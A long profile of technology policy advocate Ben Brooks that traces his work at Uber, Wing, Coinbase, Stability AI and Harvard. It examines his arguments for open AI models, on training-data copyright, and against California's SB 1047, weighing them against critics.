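# Ben Brooks: a career in technology policy, from Uber to Stability AI, Harvard and Black Forest Labs

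## Who is Ben Brooks, and what did he do before he worked on AI?

Ben Brooks is an Australian-trained law graduate who represents technology companies to lawmakers and regulators. The Berkman Klein Center, Harvard University's institute for research on the internet and society, lists him in *People* as head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, which develops image-generating AI models. He is also an affiliate of the Center, according to OpenUK's speaker biography, *Ben Brooks*. He started at the ride-sharing company Uber and also worked for Wing, which delivers goods by drone, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. He moved into AI at Stability AI, best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. He was its head of public policy by 12 July 2023, the date of his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Brooks, 2023). The Berkman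 Klein Center (2024) announced that he would join as a fellow on 1 September 2024.

### The public policy role

A head of public policy represents a company to legislators and regulators, and forms its position on the rules they propose. Uber's *Head of Public Policy & Government Relations ANZ*, an advertisement for the post in Australia and New Zealand, describes the holder as the company's primary representative with ministers, regulators and industry associations. The holder also tells senior managers which laws are coming and how they would affect the business. When a government publishes a bill, someone in this job typically looks for clauses that would stop or slow the company's product, meets the officials responsible, files a submission and perhaps testifies before a committee.

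This is advocacy, and Uber says openly that it wants strategies that support its "business objectives". Brooks described his own career in more public-minded terms in *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He said his work had always been about how to regulate in the public interest in a way "maximally compatible with open innovation".

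### Open and closed models

Much of his later work concerns the distinction between open and closed AI models. Training a model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the model's output for a given input. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private. Customers use the model through a website or an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model the developer hosts. Because every request passes through the developer's service, the developer can refuse it, filter the result, bar the customer or replace the model at short notice.

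The developer of an open-weight model, or open model for short, publishes the model file. Anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and change it by further training. The developer can see little of what they do with it and has little power to stop them.

Brooks often calls this "open source", but the term is disputed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires more than published weights. In *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (2025), by Frazier, Brooks and Patja, a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Brooks acknowledged the dispute but set it aside. He argued that public authorities care about whether a developer can download the weights, build them into a system, modify them and inspect them.

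He also conceded there that openness makes some risks worse. People can use an open model harmfully in applications that its developer cannot see. They can retrain it, which may remove its refusals of dangerous requests or bring out abilities that nobody found in the released version. Someone may also discover a fault only after release, when millions of people have copies and the developer can't practically recall them. But he said in the interview with a16z that outsiders can examine an open model before they rely on it, build on it without paying to train their own, and run it without sending their data to another company's servers.

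The difference matters for lawmaking because many safety rules depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If ordered to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model, the owner of a closed model can comply with some engineering work, but the publisher of an open model may have no way to do so.

### Education

Brooks took a combined degree in arts and law at the University of Sydney and graduated in 2016. According to the fullest account of those years, the University of Sydney's alumni profile *Intellectual satisfaction and legal literacy leads alumnus to Uber* (2017), he chose research-heavy electives in constitutional law, criminal law and jurisprudence, wrote for student publications and entered essay competitions. Later biographies differ slightly on his subjects. The European Internet Forum lists degrees in law and history, while Berkman Klein Center's *Open Source Lawfare* (2025),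 the notice for a talk he gave at Harvard, lists law, history and English. An arts degree that included both history and English would explain the difference.

Brooks was already working on technology policy as a student. His essay on regulating small commercial drones took him to the St Gallen Symposium, a conference in Switzerland, years before he worked for a drone company. Google Australia also sponsored his project with the Grattan Institute, a policy research institute in Melbourne, on government support for technology startups. He designed the study himself and based it on interviews with founders, venture capitalists and policymakers. In his second year, the arts faculty had sponsored his trip to Israel to look at startups there.

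He seems never to have practised law. He was already on Uber's policy team by June 2017, and his later biographies list policy posts but no law firm. He credited the degree with making him better at policy work. "Our policy work fundamentally involves law reform," he told the university, and he thought officials would engage more readily with someone who knew the logic of the law.

### Uber

Most of the record of Brooks's early jobs comes from speaker biographies, which speakers or their employers usually write themselves. The biographies agree on where he worked but give almost no dates. They differ on how many countries he has worked in: 23 (European Internet Forum), about 25 (AI_dev's *Ben Brooks*, from a 2024 conference), "over two dozen" (Harvard) and more than 25 (OpenUK). The total may have grown as he took on more work.

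Uber is the best documented of the three posts because of the alumni profile of 6 June 2017. Brooks was then on the company's Public Policy and Government Relations team. He had worked on political engagement or regulatory analysis in almost fifteen jurisdictions across South East Asia and Oceania, and had led government relations in countries including Vietnam and New Zealand. The European Internet Forum credits him with establishing Uber's "regulatory advocacy function", its organised effort to get rules changed. No dated evidence shows when he left.

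The rules were mostly for taxis. Many governments required a special licence for the driver and another for the vehicle or the operator, and sometimes capped the number of cabs or fixed the fares. Uber's app connected passengers with people who drove their own cars, often part-time. Many of those drivers were working illegally if the taxi rules applied in full, but if the rules did not apply, taxi firms had costs that a direct competitor avoided.

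The dispute was sharp in New Zealand, where the law required anyone carrying paying passengers to hold a passenger endorsement, an extra entitlement on the driving licence. The NZ Transport Agency said in *Transport Agency clarifying passenger transport rules for Uber drivers* that Uber had previously required its drivers in Auckland and Wellington to have the endorsement. Uber had since dropped the requirement and was letting drivers without one carry passengers in those cities and in Christchurch.

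The government was rewriting the rules at the time. Its bill was introduced in September 2016, according to the Ministry of Transport, and select committee hearings followed in November. The NZ Herald reported that Iain Lees-Galloway, a Labour member of the committee, asked two Uber representatives why the company kept operating illegally. One of them was named Brooks, very likely Ben Brooks, given his role in the country. "The NZTA is saying it's illegal and we're contesting that," he answered. Asked whether Uber would pay its drivers' fines, he said he didn't know how that would work and offered to send the information later.

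Opinion outside the company was split on the bill. Partridge (2016) attacked it in a newspaper column, *Regulation Uber Alles*, as a bureaucratic threat to Uber's low-cost model. Blue Bubble, the country's largest taxi company, told the committee that it welcomed competition and a level playing field but that the government must not compromise on safety, according to Scoop's *Blue Bubble urges Government to not step back from safety*. New rules arrived in 2017, and the ministry describes them as similar across the different kinds of small passenger service and leaving room for new technology.

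It is hard to tell how much of this was Brooks's doing. According to the university's profile, his team influenced legislation, reviews and political campaigns across the region, but the profile is based on his own account and includes no specific clause or decision that the team changed.

### Wing

Some of Brooks's biographies mention Google, by which they mean Wing, where he was Policy Development Lead. Wing began in 2012 as a project at X, a laboratory for experimental ventures that started inside Google, and is now a separate company within Alphabet, Google's parent. Ben Brooks is a different person from Dallas Brooks, who also dealt with regulators for Wing and whom ALPA's *Dallas Brooks* lists as the company's Aviation Standards and Outreach Lead.

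Aviation law developed around aircraft with a pilot on board who can see and avoid other traffic. US rules for small drones put the pilot on the ground and normally require the drone to stay within sight. Neither arrangement suits a delivery service. *Wing Drone Delivery*, a company presentation (Raju, 2026), describes a drone that weighs 5.3 kilograms, carries about one kilogram and delivers up to 10 kilometres away. If each drone needed its own pilot to keep it in sight, the labour would cost more than the delivery could earn. Wing therefore needed permission for automated flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight (BVLOS), and for one pilot to supervise many drones.

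Wing also needed authority to carry other people's goods for money. In 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air-safety regulator, granted it the first air carrier certificate for drone operations under Part 135, the rules that also cover charter flights. This is why Brooks's biographies call Wing America's first certified drone "airline". They don't credit him with winning the certificate, and no dated evidence shows that he worked at Wing as early as 2019.

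MarketScale's *Preparing Drone Delivery to Operate in One of the Busiest Airspaces* summarises an interview in which Brooks gave his views on drone rules to Grant Guillot, host of the series "Drones in America". The interview took place by 2 March 2022, when Dronestagram reposted the summary. Brooks said that existing flights beyond line of sight were extremely safe. He wanted regulators to set a level playing field, allow for the wide variety of present and future drone uses, and keep the airspace open to all of them. Wing preferred "cooperative airspace", in which operators share their flight plans and adjust their routes to avoid one another.

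He emphasized that Wing had made 100,000 deliveries in ordinary commercial service, which he said "shows the public that it can be done safely". He also urged city governments to consider more than the service's convenience, because at scale it could prevent road accidents, cut carbon emissions and connect local shops with customers.

The delivery count is decent evidence that the aircraft worked outside a test range. It is weaker evidence about safety, because MarketScale's summary includes no count of accidents or near misses. *Regulating Drone Delivery* (2024), a paper from Vanderbilt University, sets out the case for caution, citing congestion and nuisance, widespread surveillance, abuses of economic power, and harm to workers and the environment. It argues that regulators who let the industry grow too quickly could provoke a backlash that hurts the industry itself. Most of these problems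 depend on how many drones are overhead and who owns them, so a good record with few drones can't show what would happen once they become common.

Wing has since grown, reaching more than 800,000 deliveries by May 2026, according to Raju. The presentation still listed Part 108, the planned US rules for routine flights beyond line of sight, as "coming soon".

### Coinbase

Coinbase runs a platform for buying, selling and storing digital assets, mainly cryptocurrencies. Brooks worked there with the chief policy officer on the firm's "long-term vision for digital asset technology", according to the European Internet Forum. His biographies don't give his title or dates there. Milken Institute's *Faryar Shirzad* names Shirzad as chief policy officer and credits him with overseeing Coinbase's Digital Asset Policy Proposal, a plan for a separate regulatory framework for the industry. There is no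 record of whether Brooks contributed to it. A different Brooks, Brian P. Brooks, ran Coinbase's legal department. Stanford Law School's *Brian P. Brooks* (2018) describes him as a lawyer who came from the mortgage company Fannie Mae in September 2018.

The legal problem was whether a digital token is a security, like a share or a bond. American courts use a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* A scheme is an investment contract, and so a security, if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. A token that a startup sells to fund its own software can fit that description quite well, while one that people use mainly to pay for a service fits it poorly, and a token's use may change over time. Whoever issues a security must generally register it or find an exemption, and a platform that trades securities takes on the duties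 of an exchange. Decentralised finance makes this harder because it replaces banks and brokers with software running on a shared ledger, so there may be no obvious company to register.

It is unclear whether Brooks worked at Wing or Coinbase first, because his biographies list his employers in different orders and the known dates allow either sequence. He was at Uber in June 2017, at Wing at some point up to March 2022, and at Stability AI by July 2023.

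### "Regulatory empathy"

Brooks's Harvard biography describes his approach at these companies as a culture of "regulatory empathy", meant to speed up the "safe, fair, and durable reform" of new technologies. The Berkman Klein Center does not define the phrase, but it most likely means that a company should start from the regulator's concerns and offer rules that address them, instead of treating the regulator as an obstacle. That fits what Brooks told the University of Sydney in 2017, that politicians and regulators are often "uncertain or suspicious" about new technology. He recommended understanding the existing law and then presenting a compelling picture of what it should be.

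It is a method of persuasion that doesn't change the company's aims. In New Zealand, Uber disputed the transport agency's interpretation of the law while drivers without the endorsement kept carrying passengers.

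## What did he do and argue at Stability AI?

Brooks came to AI through a dispute over whether the US government should restrict Stable Diffusion. He told a16z that he first contacted the team behind the model when a congresswoman was writing to the White House to ask for export controls. She was almost certainly Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) criticised her appeal and dated it to 22 September 2022. Eshoo wrote again on 18 October, according to DataGuidance, but that letter was about AI and biosecurity and only referred back to Stable Diffusion.

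Eshoo sent the first letter, which Vote Smart has archived, to the national security adviser and the director of the White House science office a month after Stability AI released the model. She complained that anyone could run it without hard restrictions and that people had immediately used it to make pictures of beaten Asian women and pornography, some of it showing real people. The model came with a filter for offensive images, but users could get round it by editing the open code. She asked the officials to use any power they had against such releases and to investigate whether export controls could apply.

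Companies often need a licence to send controlled technology abroad. Because anyone abroad can download a published model, a strict control on Stable Diffusion could have ended its open release. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, but both were closed, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Congressman Sam Liccardo's office.

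Brooks probably joined Stability AI between Eshoo's letter and 12 July 2023, when he testified to the Senate as its head of public policy. He still held that title on 23 August 2024. The company had publicly argued for open models before he testified. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, sent the Senate the company's paper *Advocating for Open Models in AI Oversight* in May 2023. Brooks's later written answers to a senator repeat a sentence from the paper word for word, so it is hard to separate his own views in this period from his employer's.

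### Copyright

Getty Images and a group of artists were already suing Stability AI over its training data when Brooks appeared before the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee. One of those artists, Karla Ortiz, sat on the same panel.

Brooks argued that training is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. He started with how the model is trained. In his written testimony, he explained that Stable Diffusion learned from two billion pairs of images and captions, which the company had filtered from a public dataset compiled by the European nonprofit LAION. By comparing images with captions, the model learns which shapes and textures go with which words, such as how fur looks on a "dog" or light on "water". It can then combine them in a new picture, such as one of an astronaut riding a pig.

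He then argued that the finished model does not store the training images or stitch pieces of them together. As evidence, he included a generated picture of a hand with nine fingers. A program that searched a database of hands would presumably have found one with five, whereas Stable Diffusion had learned only that a hand is something flesh-coloured with a number of appendages.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. Brooks therefore argues that training a model is a transformative use that furthers the purpose of copyright law, provided the model learns only facts, ideas and structures and does not reduce anyone's enjoyment of the original works.

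Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, largely agreed, but he told the senators that developers do copy works when they assemble and prepare the training data, and that this copying is what needs a fair use defence. He thought the defence would usually succeed if the model's outputs did not resemble its inputs too closely.

Brooks acknowledged that a model can "overfit", or reproduce too much of a particular image, and that duplicates in the training data make this more likely. A determined user might then obtain a lookalike of an existing work. That September, he also told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that language models can sometimes recall material that was overrepresented in their training data, though he called this an "ancillary artefact" of learning to read and write (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The claim that a model "does not store" its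 training data may therefore be true of most of that data, but it can't be relied on for any particular work.

The senators were more interested in whether Stability AI paid the people whose works it used. When Chris Coons, who chaired the hearing, asked about this, Brooks did not answer directly and said that models need large and diverse data to be safe and effective. When Mazie Hirono asked again, he said "there is no arrangement in place" for the initial training on billions of images.

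The company instead offered an opt-out. It had received requests covering more than 160 million images and promised to honour them in upcoming training. Brooks added that the dataset's compilers had respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated collectors which pages to avoid.

An opt-out of this kind affects only future models. When Senator Alex Padilla asked how a trained model could unlearn a picture, Brooks said the company would remove the picture from the dataset and train a new model. He also said some new releases were adjusted versions of older models and might keep the same basic knowledge. Copies of older open models also stay in circulation.

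Ortiz, who has designed characters for Marvel films, said that companies had trained on almost all her work without consent, credit or compensation, and that the resulting models competed with her in her market. She wanted developers to start with public domain works and license anything more. She pointed out that many artists do not know that their work is in a dataset or how to write a robots.txt file.

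Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group, also wanted consent before training. He disputed that there were too many works for this to be practical, since licensed music services already take in millions of songs a week. He added that payment would not satisfy every artist, because some do not want their work used in certain ways at all. The Beatles, for example, stayed off streaming services for years.

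Brooks had said it was "doubtful" that the technology would have been possible without free learning from existing works. Perhaps the most awkward evidence against this claim came from Adobe, another AI developer. Its general counsel, Dana Rao, testified that Adobe had trained its image generator, Firefly, on its licensed stock photographs, openly licensed content and works whose copyright had expired. Adobe had needed extra engineering to reach the quality it wanted. This is good evidence that a company can build a commercial image model with permission, but Adobe already had a large photo library, which most startups lack. Adobe's experience also doesn't show whether the same is possible for language models, which train on far more varied material.

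In his written answers to Senator Thom Tillis that August, Brooks conceded that rules against misusing a person's likeness might need strengthening, for example where a fake implies an endorsement (*Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*; Brooks, 2023). He had told the hearing that free experimentation with an artist's style was a different matter. Because of the litigation, he declined to say who should be liable when a model's output infringes copyright. Asked about *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, a recent Supreme Court decision that had narrowed fair use, he referred back to his testimony without discussing the case.

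Tillis also asked whether AI companies should have to publish records of everything they train on. Brooks praised open datasets but accepted that developers might keep theirs closed, since the data affects how well a model performs. That position is in tension with his case for openness. Harleston had told the hearing that an artist can hardly opt out of a dataset that nobody outside the company can search.

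Brooks returned to the Senate on 29 November 2023 for a forum on transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, the seventh in a series on AI (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). In his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks wrote that hard questions "from safety to copyright" are best examined in the open. Two weeks earlier, Ed Newton-Rex, who led Stability AI's audio team, had resigned because he disagreed with the company's view that training on copyrighted works is fair use.

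Courts have since disagreed on the claim that models do not store works. In November 2025 the High Court in London accepted it in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, ruling that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. Getty had by then dropped its claim about the training. A week later a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that a model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

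Fair use is also still unsettled in the United States. A federal appeals court ruled against a legal research startup in 2026 but stressed that the case was not about generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Rights holders filed eight more AI copyright suits in November 2026, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them.

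### Open models and market power

On 12 September 2023, Brooks gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee at the first hearing of its inquiry into large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. His main argument was about competition. He said that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had cost about $100 million, which most companies could never afford. His example of a cheaper route was Meta's open model Llama 2, which Stability AI adapted within days. People downloaded the adapted version about 300,000 times in a month.

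He expected language models to become critical infrastructure, and worried about who would own it. He said the digital economy had spent 20 years with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers", and that the same mistake could happen again with AI. He also wanted businesses and public bodies to be able to keep control of the AI systems they relied on. He urged the government to make open innovation and competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and not to limit funding to the few companies building the largest models.

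Brooks also said that lawmakers confused three kinds of risk, each of which needed a different remedy:

- **Unsuitable use.** Someone may deploy an unreliable model in a sensitive setting, such as financial advice. He regarded this as a product safety problem, for which the sector's existing regulator should set minimum standards.
- **Dangerous new abilities.** The largest models may turn out to be able to help someone make a dangerous biological compound, for example. Here he accepted that a developer might have to pass an evaluation before releasing a model.
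- **Deliberate misuse.** People may adapt a model to produce disinformation or illegal images. He saw no single solution and wanted safeguards at several points: in the model, in the application built on it, and on the platforms where the content spreads.

The second was a real concession, because testing before release is one of the few safeguards that work equally well for open and closed models. He also admitted that responsibility can be unclear when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third builds the product.

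Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, presented the opposing case to the committee. He shared some of Brooks's concerns about closed models, including secrecy about training data and the advantage held by companies already ahead. But he pointed out that releasing a model openly is also a business strategy, and that societies do not share all dangerous research. He said offenders had already adapted open image models to generate child sexual abuse material. Brooks agreed with much of this and replied that the choice was not "either/or". He also announced that Stability AI was signing the White House's voluntary AI commitments that day.

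The committee's February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, came close to his position on competition. It recommended making market competition an explicit objective of AI policy and warned against rules that would stifle low-risk open models, though it declined to favour open models over closed ones. On copyright, Brooks had warned that AI development would move abroad if Britain forced companies into a licensing scheme, but the committee concluded that it was unfair for technology firms to use other people's work commercially without permission or payment.

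There is much less evidence about his work on the European Union's AI Act. His biography for the 2024 AI_dev conference says he engaged closely with the EU to protect open development and represented open developers at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. In his answers to Tillis, Brooks confirmed that Stability AI was seeking amendments to protect "grassroots developers". The final Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks, but many companies and researchers lobbied for that, and no public record shows what Brooks contributed.

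### The California bill

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Gluck (2024) explained in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable. Brooks criticized the bill in the online magazine Tech Policy Press on 23 August 2024, a week before the legislature's session ended. In *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) argued that several clauses set conditions that developers of open models could not meet, though none banned such models.

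One clause required safeguards against people misusing a model or modifying it for harmful purposes. Brooks objected that an open model's developer can't provide such safeguards, since letting others modify the model is the point of the release. Another clause required developers to make an AI system's actions traceable to the underlying model. Brooks argued that, for open models, this would require a level of surveillance incompatible with letting people run the software privately. He compared it to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

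His last objection was to the scale of harm the bill covered. He said he would have been less alarmed by duties limited to catastrophic risks such as weapons of mass destruction. But as he read the bill, a developer had to guarantee that nobody could use its model to cause $500 million in economic losses, even after spending $10 million modifying it. He argued that almost any digital technology could fail that test, including messaging apps that criminals use for fraud.

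He overstated this. The final text required developers to take reasonable care, which is less than a guarantee, and to make harms traceable only as far as reasonably possible. The $500 million figure applied mainly to damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and from crimes that a model carried out with little human oversight, so fraud over a messaging app is a poor comparison. Brooks's argument about reasonable care was stronger than the claim that compliance was impossible. He wrote that nobody would know what "reasonable" meant until a jury decided at trial, and that few developers would release an open model under that threat.

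Wiener said the bill did nothing "to stifle the power of open-source" and would affect only future models from a small group of companies. Brooks replied that the computing power and money spent on training were growing several times over each year, so the bill would soon cover harmless models. Wiener also rejected the complaint that the dangers were speculative. He told KQED that people were already trying to attack power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI should make it easier.

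Google, Mozilla and eight California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The eight included Eshoo, whose letter had brought Brooks into AI two years earlier. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the state assembly that the bill would push developers of highly capable systems towards closed models, and that openness was critical to safety. They also objected that it focused on speculative misuse while neglecting demonstrable harms such as nonconsensual pornography. Eshoo had also raised that harm in her complaints about Stable Diffusion, so her concern was not new, though she now favoured a different remedy.

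The assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the state senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His reasons only partly matched Brooks's. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, much as Brooks had argued in London that risk depends on context. But he also thought it wrong to regulate only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Senator Wiener answered in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments from the industry "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". Brooks had by then started his fellowship at Harvard.

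## What did he work on at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center?

The Berkman Klein Center brings together academics, lawyers, technologists and campaigners. According to its call for applications, fellows spend a year in Cambridge, Massachusetts, working on independent projects.

The Berkman Klein Center announced Brooks's fellowship in July 2024, while he was still at Stability AI, and he started on 1 September. The Center said he would examine how regulators and legislators were responding to generative AI, and what this meant for the development, distribution and deployment of open-source models. He had argued over the same rules for Stability AI, but his bylines from Harvard list no company job, so he was apparently no longer writing for an employer with a stake in them.

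No published source gives the fellowship's end date. Brooks was still listed as a fellow in his byline on 31 August 2025, a year after he started. The Berkman Klein Center lists Sahana Udupa, who joined with him, as "Fellow 2024–2025", so his term probably ended around then too. He was an affiliate by 8 June 2026, according to *The Real Threat Behind Closed AI Models*, the center's notice about one of his talks.

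He began with rules that limit open models indirectly. On 8 October 2024 he gave a seminar at Princeton University titled *The Opportunity, Threat, and Shadow Regulation of Open Models in AI*. He argued that few policymakers wanted to ban open source, but that well-intentioned reforms could still stop people from sharing useful models. He had made much the same complaint about SB 1047.

He made a related point to Australia's industry department. The Berkman Klein Center reported in November 2024 that he had described a model as "a component: a prediction engine" and urged the department to consider the complete system around it. If much of the risk arises in that system, regulators can act on the companies that build and run applications without restricting the model itself.

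### Chinese open models

In January 2025 Brooks and Michelle Fang, of the AI computing firm Cerebras, published *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy* in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper. American policy at the time aimed to keep the most powerful chips and the largest closed models from China. Brooks and Fang thought this overlooked the more pressing threat of Chinese companies giving capable models away. Developers were downloading Alibaba's models several million times a month. Chinese law requires such models to follow Communist Party doctrine, and businesses and governments around the world might build on them.

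They wanted the US government to invest in open models, perhaps through the sovereign wealth fund Donald Trump had proposed, and to favour them when buying AI for sensitive uses such as defence. They also asked the government not to impose export controls or licensing on open releases.

Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that came close to the best American ones on some tests. Senator Josh Hawley responded with a bill under which anyone who imported AI technology from China could face 20 years in prison, according to Futurism. The site quoted Brooks calling the bill "easily the most aggressive legislative action on AI".

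Brooks attacked such proposals in The Hill on 6 February. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center quoted, he wrote that anyone could run R1 without DeepSeek's involvement, test it for bad behaviour or modify it to remove the censorship. This is in slight tension with his January warning about the values built into Chinese models, but both points can be true because many businesses will use a model without modifying it.

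In his Harvard talk on 12 March, *Open Source Lawfare: AI Regulation After DeepSeek*, Brooks asked how a capable, free Chinese model affects a policy built on controlling chips and models. In its notice for the talk, the Berkman Klein Center said the assumptions behind that policy had been thrown "into disarray".

He explained why in the Lawfare podcast, recorded in early April and released on 9 May. DeepSeek had combined techniques that other researchers had already published, so the American lead might be easier to close than Washington thought. The company also reported using about 2,000 H800 chips, which were legal to export when it bought them, and spending just under $6 million. If that was true, controls on chips might not hold China back for long.

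Brooks acknowledged to Frazier and colleagues that critics strongly disputed these figures. The critics believed that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of advanced chips and had spent far more in total. If they were right, R1 is poor evidence that a developer can do without large amounts of computing power. It may only show that the controls came late or let chips through.

He said that if the United States stopped releasing capable open models, other countries would build on Chinese ones. This argument about dependence does not rely on the cost of R1. Microsoft (2026) made a similar argument in an open letter that August, saying that American leadership depends on an open ecosystem reaching every sector and can't be judged by a single frontier model.

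### OpenAI's open model

The podcast was prompted by OpenAI's announcement that it would release an open-weight language model. Brooks called this "hugely promising". He suspected that models were becoming interchangeable and that companies expected to earn more from the products built on them. He also liked OpenAI's commitment to test the model for risk before release, and hoped the company would improve methods for testing what others could turn an open model into.

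Brooks had a reservation about what he called the "poor cousin theory of open source", which holds that a company may publish a model if it is small or well behind the most capable current models, but should keep the best ones closed. He thought this put off the hard questions of how much risk is acceptable, who decides, and what precautions a developer owes the public. He also thought the economic benefit would come from getting good models to as many businesses as possible, which he called "safe diffusion".

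OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open language model in five years, in August 2025. Two days later it released GPT-5, a more capable closed model. This was close to the outcome Brooks had worried about.

The host, Kevin Frazier, asked Brooks what he would offer a senator who feared that open models would help someone build a biological weapon. Brooks said restrictions on models should be "a last resort, not a first resort". He wanted governments to find the gaps in existing law first, and to keep a body such as the US AI Safety Institute to watch for new dangers. He said a previous British government had asked 12 or 13 regulators whether they had the powers and resources to deal with emerging AI risks, and all but one had said yes. Their answers are reassuring about AI in banking or medicine, but less so about biological weapons, which may fall outside any sector regulator's remit.

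### The case for open models at the frontier

Brooks expanded the complaint about poor cousins into his fullest defence of openness, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025). The online publication AI Frontiers ran the essay on 31 August 2025 and also lists it under the title *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source*.

He saw OpenAI and Meta converging on the same policy. OpenAI had approved GPT-OSS partly because it was behind the frontier. Meta, long the main American champion of open models, had delayed its largest one, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed, citing new safety concerns. Brooks accepted that both companies also had commercial motives, but he worried that lawmakers would turn the same caution into rules.

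The essay repeats the concessions about risk Brooks made on the podcast, including that a dangerous open model may be impossible to withdraw. It adds that people can sometimes remove a model's refusals with "trivial ease". He also accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic measurably reduce risk by keeping their models closed, for example by cutting off users such as the Chinese military.

In his reply, he extended the argument he had made to the House of Lords for safeguards at several points. He wrote that safeguards can go beyond the model, the application and the platform: banks can block payments, security firms can fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic biology services can control access to what a weapon-maker needs.

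He then put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if there is sufficiently strong evidence that it poses an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. He thought the existing evidence fell short, and cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report. The report found that experts disagreed widely about losing control of advanced AI, and that AI's practical effect on cyberattacks and on making pandemic pathogens remained unclear. Brooks added that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages".

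That last claim described August 2025. By June 2026 the US government was concerned enough about two closed Anthropic models to put export controls on them. The argument itself also has a problem, because uncertainty about a risk doesn't show that the risk is small. A developer that waits can still publish its model later. Brooks acknowledged that a published model can't be taken back, but he did not explain why that shouldn't lower the standard of proof for restrictions.

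His argument about how the law treats developers of open and closed models was stronger. Several American states had sought to make developers of frontier models liable when other people misuse or modify them, often with exemptions for cheaper models. Once an open model exceeds the cost threshold, its developer faces liability for misuse and modifications that only the owner of a closed model could control.

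Brooks used the phrase "digital feudalism" to describe what he expected if the best models stayed closed. Workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to automate their work with AI they could not inspect, adapt or control, and would "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". As evidence of demand for models that people can adapt, he counted the modified versions that developers had shared: over 38,000 of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These totals reflect a great deal of experimentation, but they don't measure how many of the versions anyone uses.

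Brooks compared this future with today's concentrated internet economy, as he had at the House of Lords. Yet he had told Frazier in April that AI models lack the network effects that made the big internet platforms hard to leave. A social network becomes more valuable to each user as others join, but a business gains little when its neighbour uses the same model. In his view the concentration comes mainly from the cost of training, and openness does not remove that cost. Brooks partly acknowledged this in the essay, writing that only rich companies may be able to build frontier models, and that they may share them only for a time or with restrictive licences.

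He did not want everything released. Governments could restrict technology designed for crime or with no plausible lawful use, and could, if necessary, require frontier developers to:

- obtain an outside evaluation before release
- share the findings with a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute
- document a release decision that takes account of foreseeable risks.

These are real duties, and he noted that large companies had resisted weaker ones. But he did not say what level of risk should count as "unacceptable" or who should decide, although he had accused others of avoiding those questions.

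He also spoke about open source at the Global Free Speech Summit, held at Vanderbilt University at the start of October, according to Quillette (2025). The Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes him as saying that open source could make the information economy "more transparent and more competitive".

### Objections to the essay

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) had already published some of the strongest objections in *Open-Access AI*, which examined Meta's claim that open models would repeat the success of open-source software. They pointed out that a determined person could strip the safeguards from an open model for less than $200, and that others had already made a version of Llama without safeguards. The maker of a closed model can let customers adapt it through an API and still refuse to train it on illegal material.

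Brooks concedes this and relies on the other safeguards. They are most convincing for a biological weapon, which needs physical materials that a supplier can refuse to sell. They are less convincing for sexual deepfakes, which someone can make with a computer and a photograph, and which a platform can act on only after they exist. His answer on recall has a similar gap, because an evaluation before release can catch known dangers but not an ability that people discover a year later.

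Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) went further than Brooks by arguing that open-weight systems are not inherently less secure. That is plausible for users' own data, which can stay on their own systems. But it doesn't address the risk that people will use the models to harm others, which Brooks had already partly conceded.

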